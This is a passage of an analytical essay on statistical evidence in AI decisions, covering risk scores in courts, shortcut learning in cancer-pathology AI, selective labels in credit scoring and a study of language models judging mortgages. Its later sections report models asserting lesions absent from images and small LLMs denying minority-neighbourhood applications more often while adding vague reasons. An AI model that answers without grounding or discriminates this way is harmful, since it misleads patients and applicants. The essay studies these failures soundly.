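Enoch and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that courts may have no reason to care about sensitivity. They ask whether you would choose for your children a criminal justice system that convicts only on sensitive evidence, or one that also accepts other evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be fetishizing knowledge, and it is hard to disagree.

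They therefore defend the courts' reluctance on grounds of deterrence instead. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and 98 per cent of the crowd have climbed the fence. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether he pays or not, so he might as well climb. The law can deter people only if they can expect to avoid punishment by obeying it. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, accepts this reasoning but doubts that the effect is always large, since people also obey the law because they think it is right or legitimate.

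### Whether a risk score is evidence of this kind

Holm thinks it is, because a well-calibrated score of 9 out of 10 puts a person in a group in which nine in ten people have some feature, much as standing in the yard put each prisoner in a group in which 99 in 100 were guilty. In one of his examples, a county uses a system to sort calls about possible child mistreatment. A girl, Hannah, scores 3 out of 10, so nobody visits her, although three in ten children with records like hers are being mistreated.

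Chiao points out that a risk score distinguishes between people, and a good one clears many of those it should, whereas the figure for the prison yard is the same for every prisoner. A court that relied on that figure would convict all 100, including the innocent one. But among 100 defendants who all score 9 out of 10, the risk score can't identify the ten who would not reoffend.

Sensitivity divides the systems differently. Melanoma changes how a mole looks, so if the mole had been harmless, its photograph would probably have been different, and so would a lesion detector's output. The output is therefore sensitive even though it rests on statistics, and Enoch and colleagues think the same is true of DNA evidence. A reoffending score, like other forecasts, fails Nozick's strict condition, because the defendant's age and record would be the same even if he weren't going to reoffend. Developers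 could sort defendants into finer groups until the score met Roush's looser conditions, but greater accuracy alone wouldn't remove the complaint.

Whether the complaint matters depends on what the court is deciding. Convicting a man of burglary because people like him commit burglaries would repeat the injustice at the rodeo. Chiao observes that bail is different, because the court has to decide whether the defendant is a high risk, and statistics are evidence of that. But it may still be unfair to detain someone for being a high risk. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* notes that parental neglect, domestic violence and the crimes of relatives can all raise a defendant's score, though he can't influence them. A more accurate system might make this worse, because if childhood neglect does predict arrests, the system will probably give it more weight. The argument about incentives applies here too,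 since a credit score that depends on missed payments gives borrowers a reason to pay, but a defendant can do nothing to lower a score that depends on his childhood.

Holm extends the complaint to loans and medical screening, using the philosopher Lara Buchak's work on blame. If your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting, and you know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, you still can't blame Jake. Blame requires a justified belief that he did it, and how much you blame him depends on how bad the theft was, not on how likely he is to have done it. Holm argues that a bank or a clinic likewise needs a justified belief about the person, which statistics alone can't provide.

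But banks and clinics often act on probabilities without deciding what they believe. A bank can charge a riskier borrower more interest, and a surgeon may operate on a patient with a 10 per cent risk of malignancy without believing that the patient has cancer. The statistical argument is therefore a strong objection to punishing people on the basis of a score, but a weak objection to using scores in diagnosis or lending. It also carries some weight in war. An army that attacked every man in a district because most of them were fighters would be reasoning like the rodeo's organisers, and the other men would have less reason to stay out of the fighting.

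### What it costs to refuse

People who want a human to decide often say that a judge will treat each defendant as an individual. Chiao compares a judge who defers to a risk tool with one who considers the defendant's age, demeanour, criminal record, job and drug use. The second judge also relies on generalisations, about what unemployed people or drug users tend to do, and probably nobody has tested hers. Even believing a witness depends on a generalisation about how reliable people's eyesight and memory are. But a judge can also consider facts the tool has no entry for, such as that a defendant missed his last hearing because he was in hospital. This is a reason to expect her to decide unusual cases better, and anyone can test whether she does. None of this answers Susienka's view that a judge owes the defendant a decision, even if she relies entirely on generalisations.

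The harm of refusing to use AI is easiest to see in another of Holm's examples, where a country with too few eye specialists uses a system to screen diabetics for a disease that can blind them. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease and the specialists can examine only 2,000. If the system catches 90 per cent of the sick and clears 85 per cent of the healthy, it will refer 450 sick patients and 1,425 healthy ones, and the specialists can see them all. If the specialists instead chose 2,000 patients at random, they would find only about 100 of the sick, leaving about 350 more people with an undetected disease. Holm finds it hard to accept that his argument would rule out such a system, and concludes that other values, including accuracy, can outweigh the objection to statistical evidence. In a criminal court, if a system really was more accurate than the judges, refusing to use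 it would lead to additional time in jail or new crimes.

Somebody can also take responsibility for the screening system, which would meet Sparrow and Flenady's demand. The head of the health service can examine the evidence, decide to adopt the system, and answer for the 50 sick patients it sends home. Susienka could object that this official has never met those patients and doesn't bear the weight of deciding about any one of them. But without the system, about 40 of the 50 wouldn't have seen a specialist either.

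## Cancer: detecting the disease or something that accompanies it

The case for using AI to screen diabetics assumed that the system would detect 90 per cent of patients with the disease it screened for in the clinics that used it. But a system can reach a figure like that in a test by detecting something that accompanies the disease instead of the disease itself. Cancer is a good subject for examining how much testing alone can establish, because hospitals have better labels than any bank or court.

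### How good the labels are

When a lump or a mole looks suspicious, a surgeon can take a sample and a pathologist can examine its cells under a microscope, which comes close to observing the target feature itself. But pathologists judge by eye, and they sometimes disagree about the same slide, especially when the cells look abnormal but not plainly malignant. If a pathologist mislabelled 50 of 1,000 slides, a system that was right about every patient would score only 95 per cent, while a system that had learned to reproduce the pathologist's mistakes could score 100. So once two systems are about as good as the people who supplied the labels, testing them against those labels can't show which is better.

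Most people with a clear scan never have a biopsy. Researchers usually count them as healthy if no cancer appears within the next year or two, so they can record "harmless" as the correct result when everyone missed a slow-growing tumour.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the patient. Doctors call the discovery of such a tumour overdiagnosis. The pathologist's label is correct, since the cells are malignant, but a patient deciding about surgery wants to know whether the tumour will hurt her. If 15 of every 100 cancers found by screening were of this kind, a system that found all 100 would have a perfect record, and 15 people would have treatment they didn't need. Follow-up can't identify the 15, because a surgeon has already removed their tumours. A more sensitive detector could make the problem worse by finding more of these tumours.

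### Predicting a mutation from a slide

After a pathologist has found cancer, doctors often want to know which mutations the tumour carries, because this affects the choice of drugs. Laboratories can test the tissue for these mutations, but the equipment is expensive and many patients have no access to it. Several groups have therefore trained networks to predict mutations from the stained slides that pathologists already prepare. The training labels come from laboratory tests and are reliable, so any problems must lie mostly in what the networks learn from the slides.

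Muhammad Dawood and colleagues checked such networks in a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Their main finding was that a network's success at predicting one marker often depends on other markers that tend to occur with it.

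The clearest example is BRAF, a gene that can drive a tumour's growth when it mutates. In bowel cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), which arises when a tumour's cells can no longer repair certain copying errors in their DNA. MSI changes how a tumour looks. For example, immune cells crowd into it, and parts of it may fill with mucus. A network trained on slides labelled "BRAF mutated" or "not mutated" can therefore greatly reduce its errors by learning to recognise MSI.

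Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Of 1,000 bowel tumours, 150 have MSI and 100 have a BRAF mutation:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 75 | 75 |
| No MSI | 25 | 825 |

A network that recognises MSI perfectly, and responds to nothing else, will label the 150 tumours in the upper row as mutated. It correctly labels 75 per cent of the mutated tumours and 91.7 per cent of the others (825 of 900). For a yes-or-no output, the AUC is the average of these two figures, here 0.83, which most readers of a medical journal would consider good. But the network gives the same output for every tumour within a row, so within either row its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

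Dawood and colleagues held the related markers fixed by testing the networks only on tumours with MSI, for instance, or only on high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy "fell substantially", according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Predictions of MSI also got worse when the researchers compared only patients who were alike in other linked features.

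They also used permutation tests, as The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports. One way to run such a test is to shuffle the BRAF labels among the tumours with MSI, shuffle them separately among the rest, and score the network against the shuffled labels. The imaginary MSI detector would still have an AUC of 0.83, which would show that it had no information about BRAF beyond what MSI supplies. Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels across their whole collection of faces, so their test couldn't show whether a classifier had any information beyond what an accompanying feature supplies.

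An earlier study by Niehues and colleagues (2023), *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, measured such a fall using slides from a British group of 2,190 patients with bowel cancer. Their best image-only network predicted BRAF mutations with an AUC of 0.82 overall, but 0.73 among tumours with MSI and 0.66 among tumours without it, the last with a margin of error of 0.10. They retrained the network for each subgroup, so part of the fall may be due to having fewer slides to learn from. But a model that received only the patient's age and sex and the tumour's location reached 0.77.

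Dawood and colleagues made a similar comparison with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. For some markers, the networks scored just over 80 per cent for accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for grade alone. The University of Warwick doesn't say which measure of accuracy these figures use. On any measure, a hospital that already has the grade would gain little by buying the network.

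Confusing BRAF mutations with MSI could harm patients, because doctors often treat tumours with MSI using immunotherapy and consider different drugs for a BRAF mutation. Doctors also use the BRAF test when looking for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers. *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer* explains that they do this after testing for MSI. A BRAF mutation in a tumour with MSI suggests that the patient doesn't have Lynch syndrome. A network that recognised BRAF mutations only through MSI would give the same answer for all patients with MSI, so it couldn't help doctors tell which of them might have the syndrome.

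### Whether MSI is a distraction or part of the disease

Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, found the same dependence and interpreted it more favourably. They trained a network on 731 patients to predict many mutations at once and tested it on 645 others. Its AUC for BRAF was 0.78, but it tended to give high BRAF scores to tumours that had MSI but no BRAF mutation. A version trained without any MSI labels had almost the same AUC for BRAF, which isn't surprising if MSI has a visible appearance on the slides. They call this appearance "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that it is part of the disease.

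The biology gives them some support. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes how BRAF mutations frequently lead to chemical changes that switch off many other genes. One of the genes switched off may be needed for DNA repair, and in those tumours the BRAF mutation causes the appearance associated with MSI. Without the mutation the tumour would probably have looked different, so the network's output partly tracks BRAF. Comparing only tumours with MSI therefore discards evidence of the mutation, and a fall in accuracy within subgroups doesn't prove that the network was responding to something irrelevant.

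But tumours can also develop MSI without a BRAF mutation, or a BRAF mutation without MSI, and the network tends to be wrong about both. Whether its reliance on MSI is a fault depends on what the doctor already knows. If nobody has tested a tumour for MSI, looking as though it has MSI is evidence about BRAF, but if the MSI result is already in the file, the network's prediction mostly duplicates it. Among tumours without MSI, Gustav and colleagues found AUCs of 0.60 to 0.70 for several genes, so there may be a weaker signal that is specific to each mutation. However, they had only 39 tumours with a BRAF mutation and no MSI.

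Another limit of tests within subgroups is that they can only rule out shortcuts through variables that somebody thought of and recorded for every patient, such as MSI or grade.

### The hospital in the slide

Niehues and colleagues also tested their network on 2,448 patients in Germany, where its AUC for BRAF was 0.81, almost the same as in Britain. By the usual standard the network passed external validation, but it did so because BRAF and MSI go together in Germany too. A test in another country can expose a shortcut that depends on local habits or equipment, but not one that depends on something that accompanies the target feature everywhere.

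Local shortcuts are common enough to make the test worthwhile. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays could also recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and often did worse at hospitals they hadn't been trained on. Winkler's experiments with ink on skin followed in 2019. Ink doesn't mislead every network, however. Pathologists had drawn on most of the slides that Gustav and colleagues used, and heat maps suggested that the network gave these marks little weight, though heat maps are weak evidence that a network ignores something.

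In pathology, the more worrying marks are invisible to most doctors. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently, and a network can pick up the differences. Many new cancer detectors start from a foundation model, a large network, trained on millions of tissue images, that turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that measures how much these numbers reflect the laboratory rather than the tissue. It covers about 100,000 patches, 28 types of tissue or tumour, and 34 medical centres.

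Researchers tested 20 foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. A simple classifier could identify the hospital that a patch came from with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy, using only a model's numbers, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work. In one case, a detector confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the detector associated with healthy tissue.

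The 88 to 98 per cent shows only that information about the hospital is present. Whether a cancer detector learns to use it depends on the training cases. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), if one hospital contributes mostly malignant tissue and another mostly benign, a detector can do well by recognising the stain or the scanner. Models' mistakes also provide evidence that they use hospital information. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of ten models, found that errors in identifying the type of cancer were attributable to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

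PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, compares each patch with its neighbours, the patches whose numbers are most similar to its own. It counts the neighbours that show the same kind of tissue but come from a different hospital, and those that come from the same hospital but show a different kind of tissue. The index is roughly the first group's share of the two combined, so 70 of the first and 30 of the second would give 0.7. A model whose numbers reflected only biology would score 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in a 2025 version of the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

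Developers are already improving these scores. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes extra training that raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their results on other benchmarks. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) described a method that brought several models to about 0.9. A hospital should still want to see a detector's actual errors, because the foundation model's index doesn't measure how many patients a detector built on it will misdiagnose.

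Comparing patients within a single hospital can remove differences in disease as well as differences in scanners and staining. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) made this comparison for predictions of how many mutations a tumour carries. Across five foundation models, the AUC fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.60–0.69. But each site in those data had supplied only one type of cancer. The models may have been recognising the type of cancer, which is a fact about the disease, and the comparison can't separate that from the stain.

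### Changing only the scanner

A cleaner method is to change only the irrelevant feature, as in photographing the same mole with and without ink. For a collection called *SCORPION* (2025), researchers at the company Lunit scanned each of 480 tissue samples on five different scanners. The five images of each sample show identical tissue, so if a detector classifies one as malignant and another as benign, the scanner caused the difference.

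According to the studies reviewed in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), a detector's AUC usually stays about the same when researchers rescan slides, but its probabilities shift. If a new scanner lowers every score by ten points, a hospital that operates on everyone above a fixed cut-off will miss some cancers it would have caught with the old scanner.

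*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled experiments in which researchers stained and scanned tissue from sarcomas, a rare and varied group of tumours, in different ways. Several foundation models performed well despite these differences, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

Passing this test shows that a detector doesn't depend on the particular thing the researchers changed. It doesn't show that the detector responds to cancer, since a program that answered "harmless" to every image would also pass.

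### Hiding the lesion

The opposite experiment removes the disease and leaves the rest of the picture in place. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tried this on nine recent commercial models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4. All nine are general-purpose models that can answer questions about a picture. The researchers used an editing program to replace polyps, brain tumours, breast lesions and other findings with plausible surrounding tissue, then asked questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

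Editing can leave traces, and a model might respond to those. The researchers therefore made a second version of each image in which they edited a patch of the same shape somewhere else and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

P(lesion denied | lesion erased) − P(lesion denied | other patch edited)

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. A model that denied 90 per cent of the erased lesions and 10 per cent of the intact ones would score 0.8. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0, and so would one that answered "absent" whenever it noticed any editing.

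The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They correctly reported a lesion in 83 to 89 per cent of the images that still had one, but they also reported a lesion in 41 to 62 per cent of the images that no longer had one. The wording of the question alone can't explain these false reports, because none of the models reported a lesion when the researchers showed them a plain grey rectangle.

Imperfect erasure explains part of this result. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and they still saw the lesion in 16. In the other 20, the models reported the lesion 43 per cent of the time. That is a small sample, and only one specialist judged each image, but unless the specialists missed something, the models often based their answers on the rest of the image.

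The researchers then trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 9.6 per cent of the erased lesions as present. But on 103 pairs of unedited frames, it did no better than before this training. Each pair came from one patient's colonoscopy, and only one of the two frames showed a polyp. On images from new sources, the model found 48 per cent of the lesions, whereas Gemini 4 Argon found 74 per cent. A developer who trains a model on a test for shortcuts can improve the model's score without making it much better at finding disease.

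If a model still reports a lesion after it has been fully erased from the image, its answer didn't depend on seeing the lesion. A changed answer shows only that something in the erased area mattered. For example, a model that detects the ink ring around a mole, rather than the mole itself, would also change its answer if an editor erased both.

### Swapping the image or taking it away

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems whether a chest X-ray showed a finding such as pneumonia. They then replaced the whole X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was the opposite, and asked again. A system that read X-rays perfectly would change every answer. Four of the systems changed about half of the answers they had first got right, and one of the others answered "yes" whatever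 X-ray it was given.

Two of the systems received no X-ray. One of them, a medical language model, answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly from the text alone and scored higher than two systems that had the image. On a set of questions where every finding was present, it scored 92 per cent because it nearly always answered "yes"; answering "yes" every time would have scored 100. The systems in this study can be downloaded by anyone and are weaker than the best commercial models. On a balanced set of 200 cases, they scored between 50 and 73 per cent, while two radiologists scored 86 and 82.

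Two papers from 2025 had similar results. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* removed the images from 175 multiple-choice questions that doctors had agreed nobody could answer without them. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, and most models scored well above that. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent, mainly because it often refused to answer, which was sensible. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, researchers replaced the images in 60 Italian cases, and the accuracy of four models fell by between 2.4 and 27.9 percentage points.

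Removing the images from a benchmark is a good way to check whether it measures image reading at all. But the result depends so much on whether the model guesses or refuses that it is poor evidence of what the model does with an image when it has one.

Alfred could run all these experiments without looking at the network's weights, so a reliabilist needn't concede that hospitals must understand how a network works. But he would have to give up the idea that a good score on held-out cases is enough, and he would need a pathologist to explain MSI, stains and scanners before he could choose which experiments to run.

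### When a correlate is good enough

A hospital might not care whether a network detects a disease or something that reliably accompanies it, as long as the network helps it decide whom to test. Dawood and colleagues accept that networks like these can be useful for triage, or sorting patients by how urgently they need a proper test. Radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial similarly used an AI score to decide how closely to check each mammogram.

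The reply is strongest for MSI. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a review of 30 studies in which networks correctly identified 90 per cent of tumours with MSI and 86 per cent of those without it. Niehues and colleagues chose a low cut-off to miss very few tumours with MSI. In their British group, the network flagged 875 of 1,774 tumours, including 236 of the 245 with MSI. A laboratory that tested only the flagged tumours would have run about half as many tests and missed nine cases. All the flagged patients would have had a proper test before anyone chose a treatment, so the 639 false alarms would have done little harm beyond the cost of testing.

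The network detected 90.5 per cent of the tumours with MSI in Germany at the same cut-off, down from 96.3 per cent, although its AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. It missed about 20 of 210 cases. The German group included more cancers of the rectum, which were particularly hard for the network to classify. A hospital that relies on a correlate for triage therefore has to check the cut-off on its own patients, and again when it buys a new scanner.

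Using the look of MSI to decide whom to test for BRAF is much riskier. In the invented example, the network finds 75 of the 100 mutated tumours, and the 25 it misses are the ones without MSI. No patient with such a tumour would be tested. Real networks do a little better, but they also tend to miss BRAF-mutated tumours without MSI, which are particularly aggressive. Finding 75 per cent of mutated tumours on average might be tolerable for triage if the misses were random, but here the patients missed are ones who badly need the test.

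To be useful, a correlate must also give the doctor new information. A network that mostly reproduces tumour grade is little help to a pathologist who has just graded the tumour, but it might be valuable in a clinic with no pathologist.

Hospitals can look for missed cases by also sending a random sample of unflagged tumours to the laboratory. In the German group, about 20 of the 1,481 unflagged tumours had MSI. A sample of 200 would contain about three with MSI on average, and would have a roughly 6 per cent chance of containing none. A hospital would therefore have to keep sampling for some time before it could tell whether the missed patients had anything in common.

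## Credit: scoring people whose repayment was never observed

A bank cannot check its predictions about the people it refuses, because someone without a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. Its record of correct predictions therefore covers only applicants who once looked safe enough to lend to. A hospital, by contrast, can check what its detector misses by sending some unflagged tumours to the laboratory. People disagree about whether the bank's record also supports predictions about applicants who looked different.

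### Four meanings of "creditworthy"

When a bank calls Lucie a poor risk, it may mean that she is unlikely to repay this loan on these terms, that she is unable to repay it, that she is unwilling to, or that lending to her would lose the bank money. A rich man may ignore bills he could pay, while a carer on a small income may want to repay but lack the money. Either of them might repay £500 and default on £50,000, so the likelihood of repayment depends on the size of the loan, the interest rate and the time allowed, as well as on the borrower.

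American lenders assess ability to pay partly in a separate test. Blattner and Nelson (2021) explain in *How Costly is Noise?* that credit scores leave out income, which lenders typically check when they test whether the applicant can afford the payments. Their model of a mortgage lender also shows why the borrowers most likely to repay are not always the most profitable. The lender's profit is its interest and fees, minus its costs and its share of the losses from default. A lender that passes most of the default risk to somebody else can profit from borrowers who are quite likely to default. Conversely, a customer who clears her credit card every month is very likely to repay, but the bank earns no interest from her.

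Datasets also differ in what they count as a bad loan. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses data from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that record whether a borrower defaulted within five months. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row. Someone who pays for a year and then stops would be labelled a bad borrower in the Spanish data but not in the Australian data.

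### What 400 refusals hide

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank lends to 600 of them, and 30 default. The default rate among borrowers is 5 per cent, but nobody knows how the other 400 would have behaved. If they would all have repaid, the rate for all applicants is

30 / 1,000 = 3 per cent

and if they would all have defaulted, it is

(30 + 400) / 1,000 = 43 per cent

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be recorded. Courts have the same gap in their bail data. The range is 40 percentage points wide because the bank refused 40 per cent of applicants. A margin of error shrinks as cases accumulate, but this range would be just as wide with a million applicants if the bank still refused 40 per cent of them.

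The gap can also make it impossible to tell which of two scores is better. In an example adapted from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), a bank lends to 250 of 1,000 applicants who look identical on paper, and 125 of the borrowers default. A rule that predicts everyone will repay and a rule that predicts everyone will default are each correct for half of the borrowers. But if the other 750 applicants would all have repaid, the first rule is correct for 875 applicants and the second for 125. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed.

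About a third of 372,346 applications to the Commonwealth Bank led to a loan, and 2 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. The default rate for all applicants could therefore be anywhere from about 0.7 to 67 per cent, depending on how many of those without loans would have defaulted. Some of them had turned down the bank's terms rather than been refused, perhaps because a rival had offered better ones.

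The people a lender refuses can be very different from the people it accepts. The lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66 per cent went bad, compared with 39 per cent of the loans it had approved in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test how well a lender can judge a credit score without data on the people it refuses. Estimates based on accepted applicants alone missed the score's true AUC by about 0.12, the difference between a mediocre score and a good one.

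Alfred could reply that a bank needs repayment records only for the people it lends to. This is fair as long as the bank uses a new score only to choose among applicants the old score would have accepted. But the bank would still have no evidence that its refusals are correct, and those are the decisions people like Lucie dispute.

### Ways to narrow the range

The easiest remedy is to assume how the refused applicants would have repaid. A bank might assume that they would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same entries in their files. That is reasonable if a formula made every decision using only those entries. It fails if loan officers also used facts that the file leaves out, for example by turning down a man with a good score because a court has ordered him to pay a debt. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted is no safer. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained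 a score on that assumption, its AUC on the random loans was 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a score that ignored refused applicants. The best of their methods for guessing the missing outcomes reached 0.82, and they consider the potential of such methods modest.

A bank can also assume limits on the refused applicants' default rate instead of a single figure. If the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted at between one and two times the borrowers' rate of 5 per cent, they would have added 20 to 40 defaults, and the rate for all 1,000 would be between 5 and 7 per cent. Rambachan and colleagues applied a limit of this kind to the Australian data, comparing applicants with the same recorded details. Assuming that those without loans would have defaulted as often as those with loans, a test score had an AUC of 0.637. Assuming instead that they could have been up to one and a half times as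 likely to default, the AUC was between 0.575 and 0.705. The range reflects uncertainty that a single number leaves out, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and the bank's own records can't show whether one and a half is too low.

Lending to some refused applicants at random provides real evidence of how they repay. If the bank lends to 40 of its 400 refused applicants in this way and 8 default, it can estimate a default rate of 20 per cent for the refused group, with a margin of about 12 points. The rate for all 1,000 applicants is then roughly 11 per cent, and probably between 6 and 16. The bank must assume that next year's applicants will resemble this year's, and that it would offer later loans on the same terms as the trial loans. It also loses money on the trial loans that default, as Monedo did on about 1,300 bad loans.

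Choosing which applicants to learn about can reduce the number of outcomes a lender needs to uncover. In Mansouri's experiments, uncovering about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes this way typically removed 61 per cent of the uncertainty about a score's worst errors, compared with 16 per cent when the same number were chosen at random. However, Mansouri already knew whether these loans had been repaid and had deliberately hidden the outcomes. A bank can find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid only by lending her the money.

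Economists often look for lenders that differ in leniency. Suppose a second bank receives 1,000 similar applicants, lends to 700 of them, and has 45 defaults. Its extra 100 borrowers add 15 defaults, so people just below the stricter bank's cut-off seem to default at a rate of about 15 per cent. This estimate requires that the two banks attract the same kind of applicant, offer similar terms, and rank applicants in the same order, so that the lenient bank accepts everybody the strict one would. Rambachan and colleagues think this last condition is particularly unlikely to hold when cases are randomly assigned to officials. Repayment also remains unobserved for the 300 people whom both banks would refuse, so the default rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 4.5 to 34.5 per cent.

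Blattner and Nelson used a version of this method. American regulators examine how well banks serve their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. Some people who would otherwise have been refused therefore get loans, and their repayment can be observed. To estimate the risk of applicants further below the cut-off, Blattner and Nelson had to assume that risk follows a bell curve. They also looked at how refused mortgage applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. More than 90 per cent of applicants had at least one such account. This approach assumes that somebody who falls 90 days behind on a credit card would also have fallen behind on a mortgage, but some people will skip a card payment to keep their home.

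### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson used defaults on these other debts to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, works for different people. They used the credit reports of 50 million consumers from 2009 to 2017. The score's AUC was 0.72 for mortgage applicants with thin files (only one or two accounts) and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14 accounts.

Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A single AUC for all applicants would not show these differences, so it is a poor guide to how far the bank should trust Lucie's score of 550 if she has only one credit card.

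Blattner and Nelson tested whether credit scores are less accurate for disadvantaged applicants because the formula suits the majority better. They trained their own models, some of them on 219 entries from each credit report. Neither fitting separate models for each group nor, in another trial, giving the groups equal weight changed the gap in accuracy much. About half of the gap came from the contents of the credit files, because disadvantaged applicants more often had few accounts, a past default or only one type of loan.

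Most of the rest concerned people who had never defaulted before. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are more exposed to recessions and other shocks. To predict it better, a bank needs more information about these people, such as a record of rent payments, rather than a more sophisticated network. Even then, some of them will be hard to predict. Blattner and Nelson estimate, from a model of lenders rather than a trial, that equally precise scores would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates.

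### Equally accurate scores that disagree

Even a lender with complete records may face the choice that worried Lazar, between equally accurate scoring models that disagree about the same applicant. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical data, distinguishes it from error, because an equally valid model may reverse even a correct prediction. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe the position of a lender whose model refuses someone whom another, equally accurate model would accept.

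Models disagree most when they have no mistakes in common. If two models are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants but share 80 of those mistakes, they disagree about only 40 people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes from data on reoffending that disagreement may be far less severe than in the worst case, even when many good models exist. It also notes that knowing where models disagree helps in deciding how to handle the disagreement. For example, a bank could use the score to decide the cases on which all its good models agree and have a loan officer investigate the others.

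Missing outcomes make the problem worse. Rambachan and colleagues compared a score trained only on people who got loans with one that allowed for applicants without loans being up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent to the third of applicants rated safest, switching scores would reverse its decision on 10.1 per cent of all applications. The bank can't tell which score is better without knowing whether the applicants without loans would have repaid.

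### When the price helps cause the default

A credit score can also change what it predicts. Suppose two people with identical finances each borrow £10,000 over three years. One has a good score and borrows at 6 per cent a year, so she owes about £304 a month. The other has a poor score because he has little credit history, so he borrows at 30 per cent and owes about £425 a month. If each has £350 a month left after rent and food, she can repay and he can't. The bank then records his default as a correct prediction, and the next version of the score is trained on it.

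The prediction was correct in one sense, because he was unlikely to repay that loan on those terms. But he could have repaid a loan at 6 per cent, and the score would have been wrong about him if the bank had charged him what it charged her. When the bank calls him "high risk", it leaves out that its own terms helped make him so.

A lender can't tell from defaults alone how often a high interest rate causes a borrower to default. People who accept a loan at 30 per cent may already be desperate, and many would have defaulted at 6 per cent too. To separate the two explanations, the lender would have to offer different rates at random to people with the same score. Blattner and Nelson's model can't separate them because it leaves out pricing and treats the chance of default as depending only on the borrower.

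Refusing someone a loan can also keep her score from becoming more reliable, because she can't build a repayment record and her file stays thin. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis". *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), based on fieldwork among digital lenders in Kenya, describes a related effect in which borrowers adjust their behaviour because lenders use data about everything from farming to sports betting. Scoring therefore partly shapes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

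### Language models that judge applications

Some lenders now use language models to read documents, and a few researchers have asked such models to make lending decisions. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models 8,373 real American mortgage applications. Each application came in two versions with the same income, debts and loan. One version described the applicant's real neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other described a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. The models had to approve or deny each application and choose their reasons for any denial from the nine that American lenders report to the government.

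Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 per cent of applications in the Hispanic-neighbourhood version and 34.0 per cent in the other. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version. The added reasons often included "Other".

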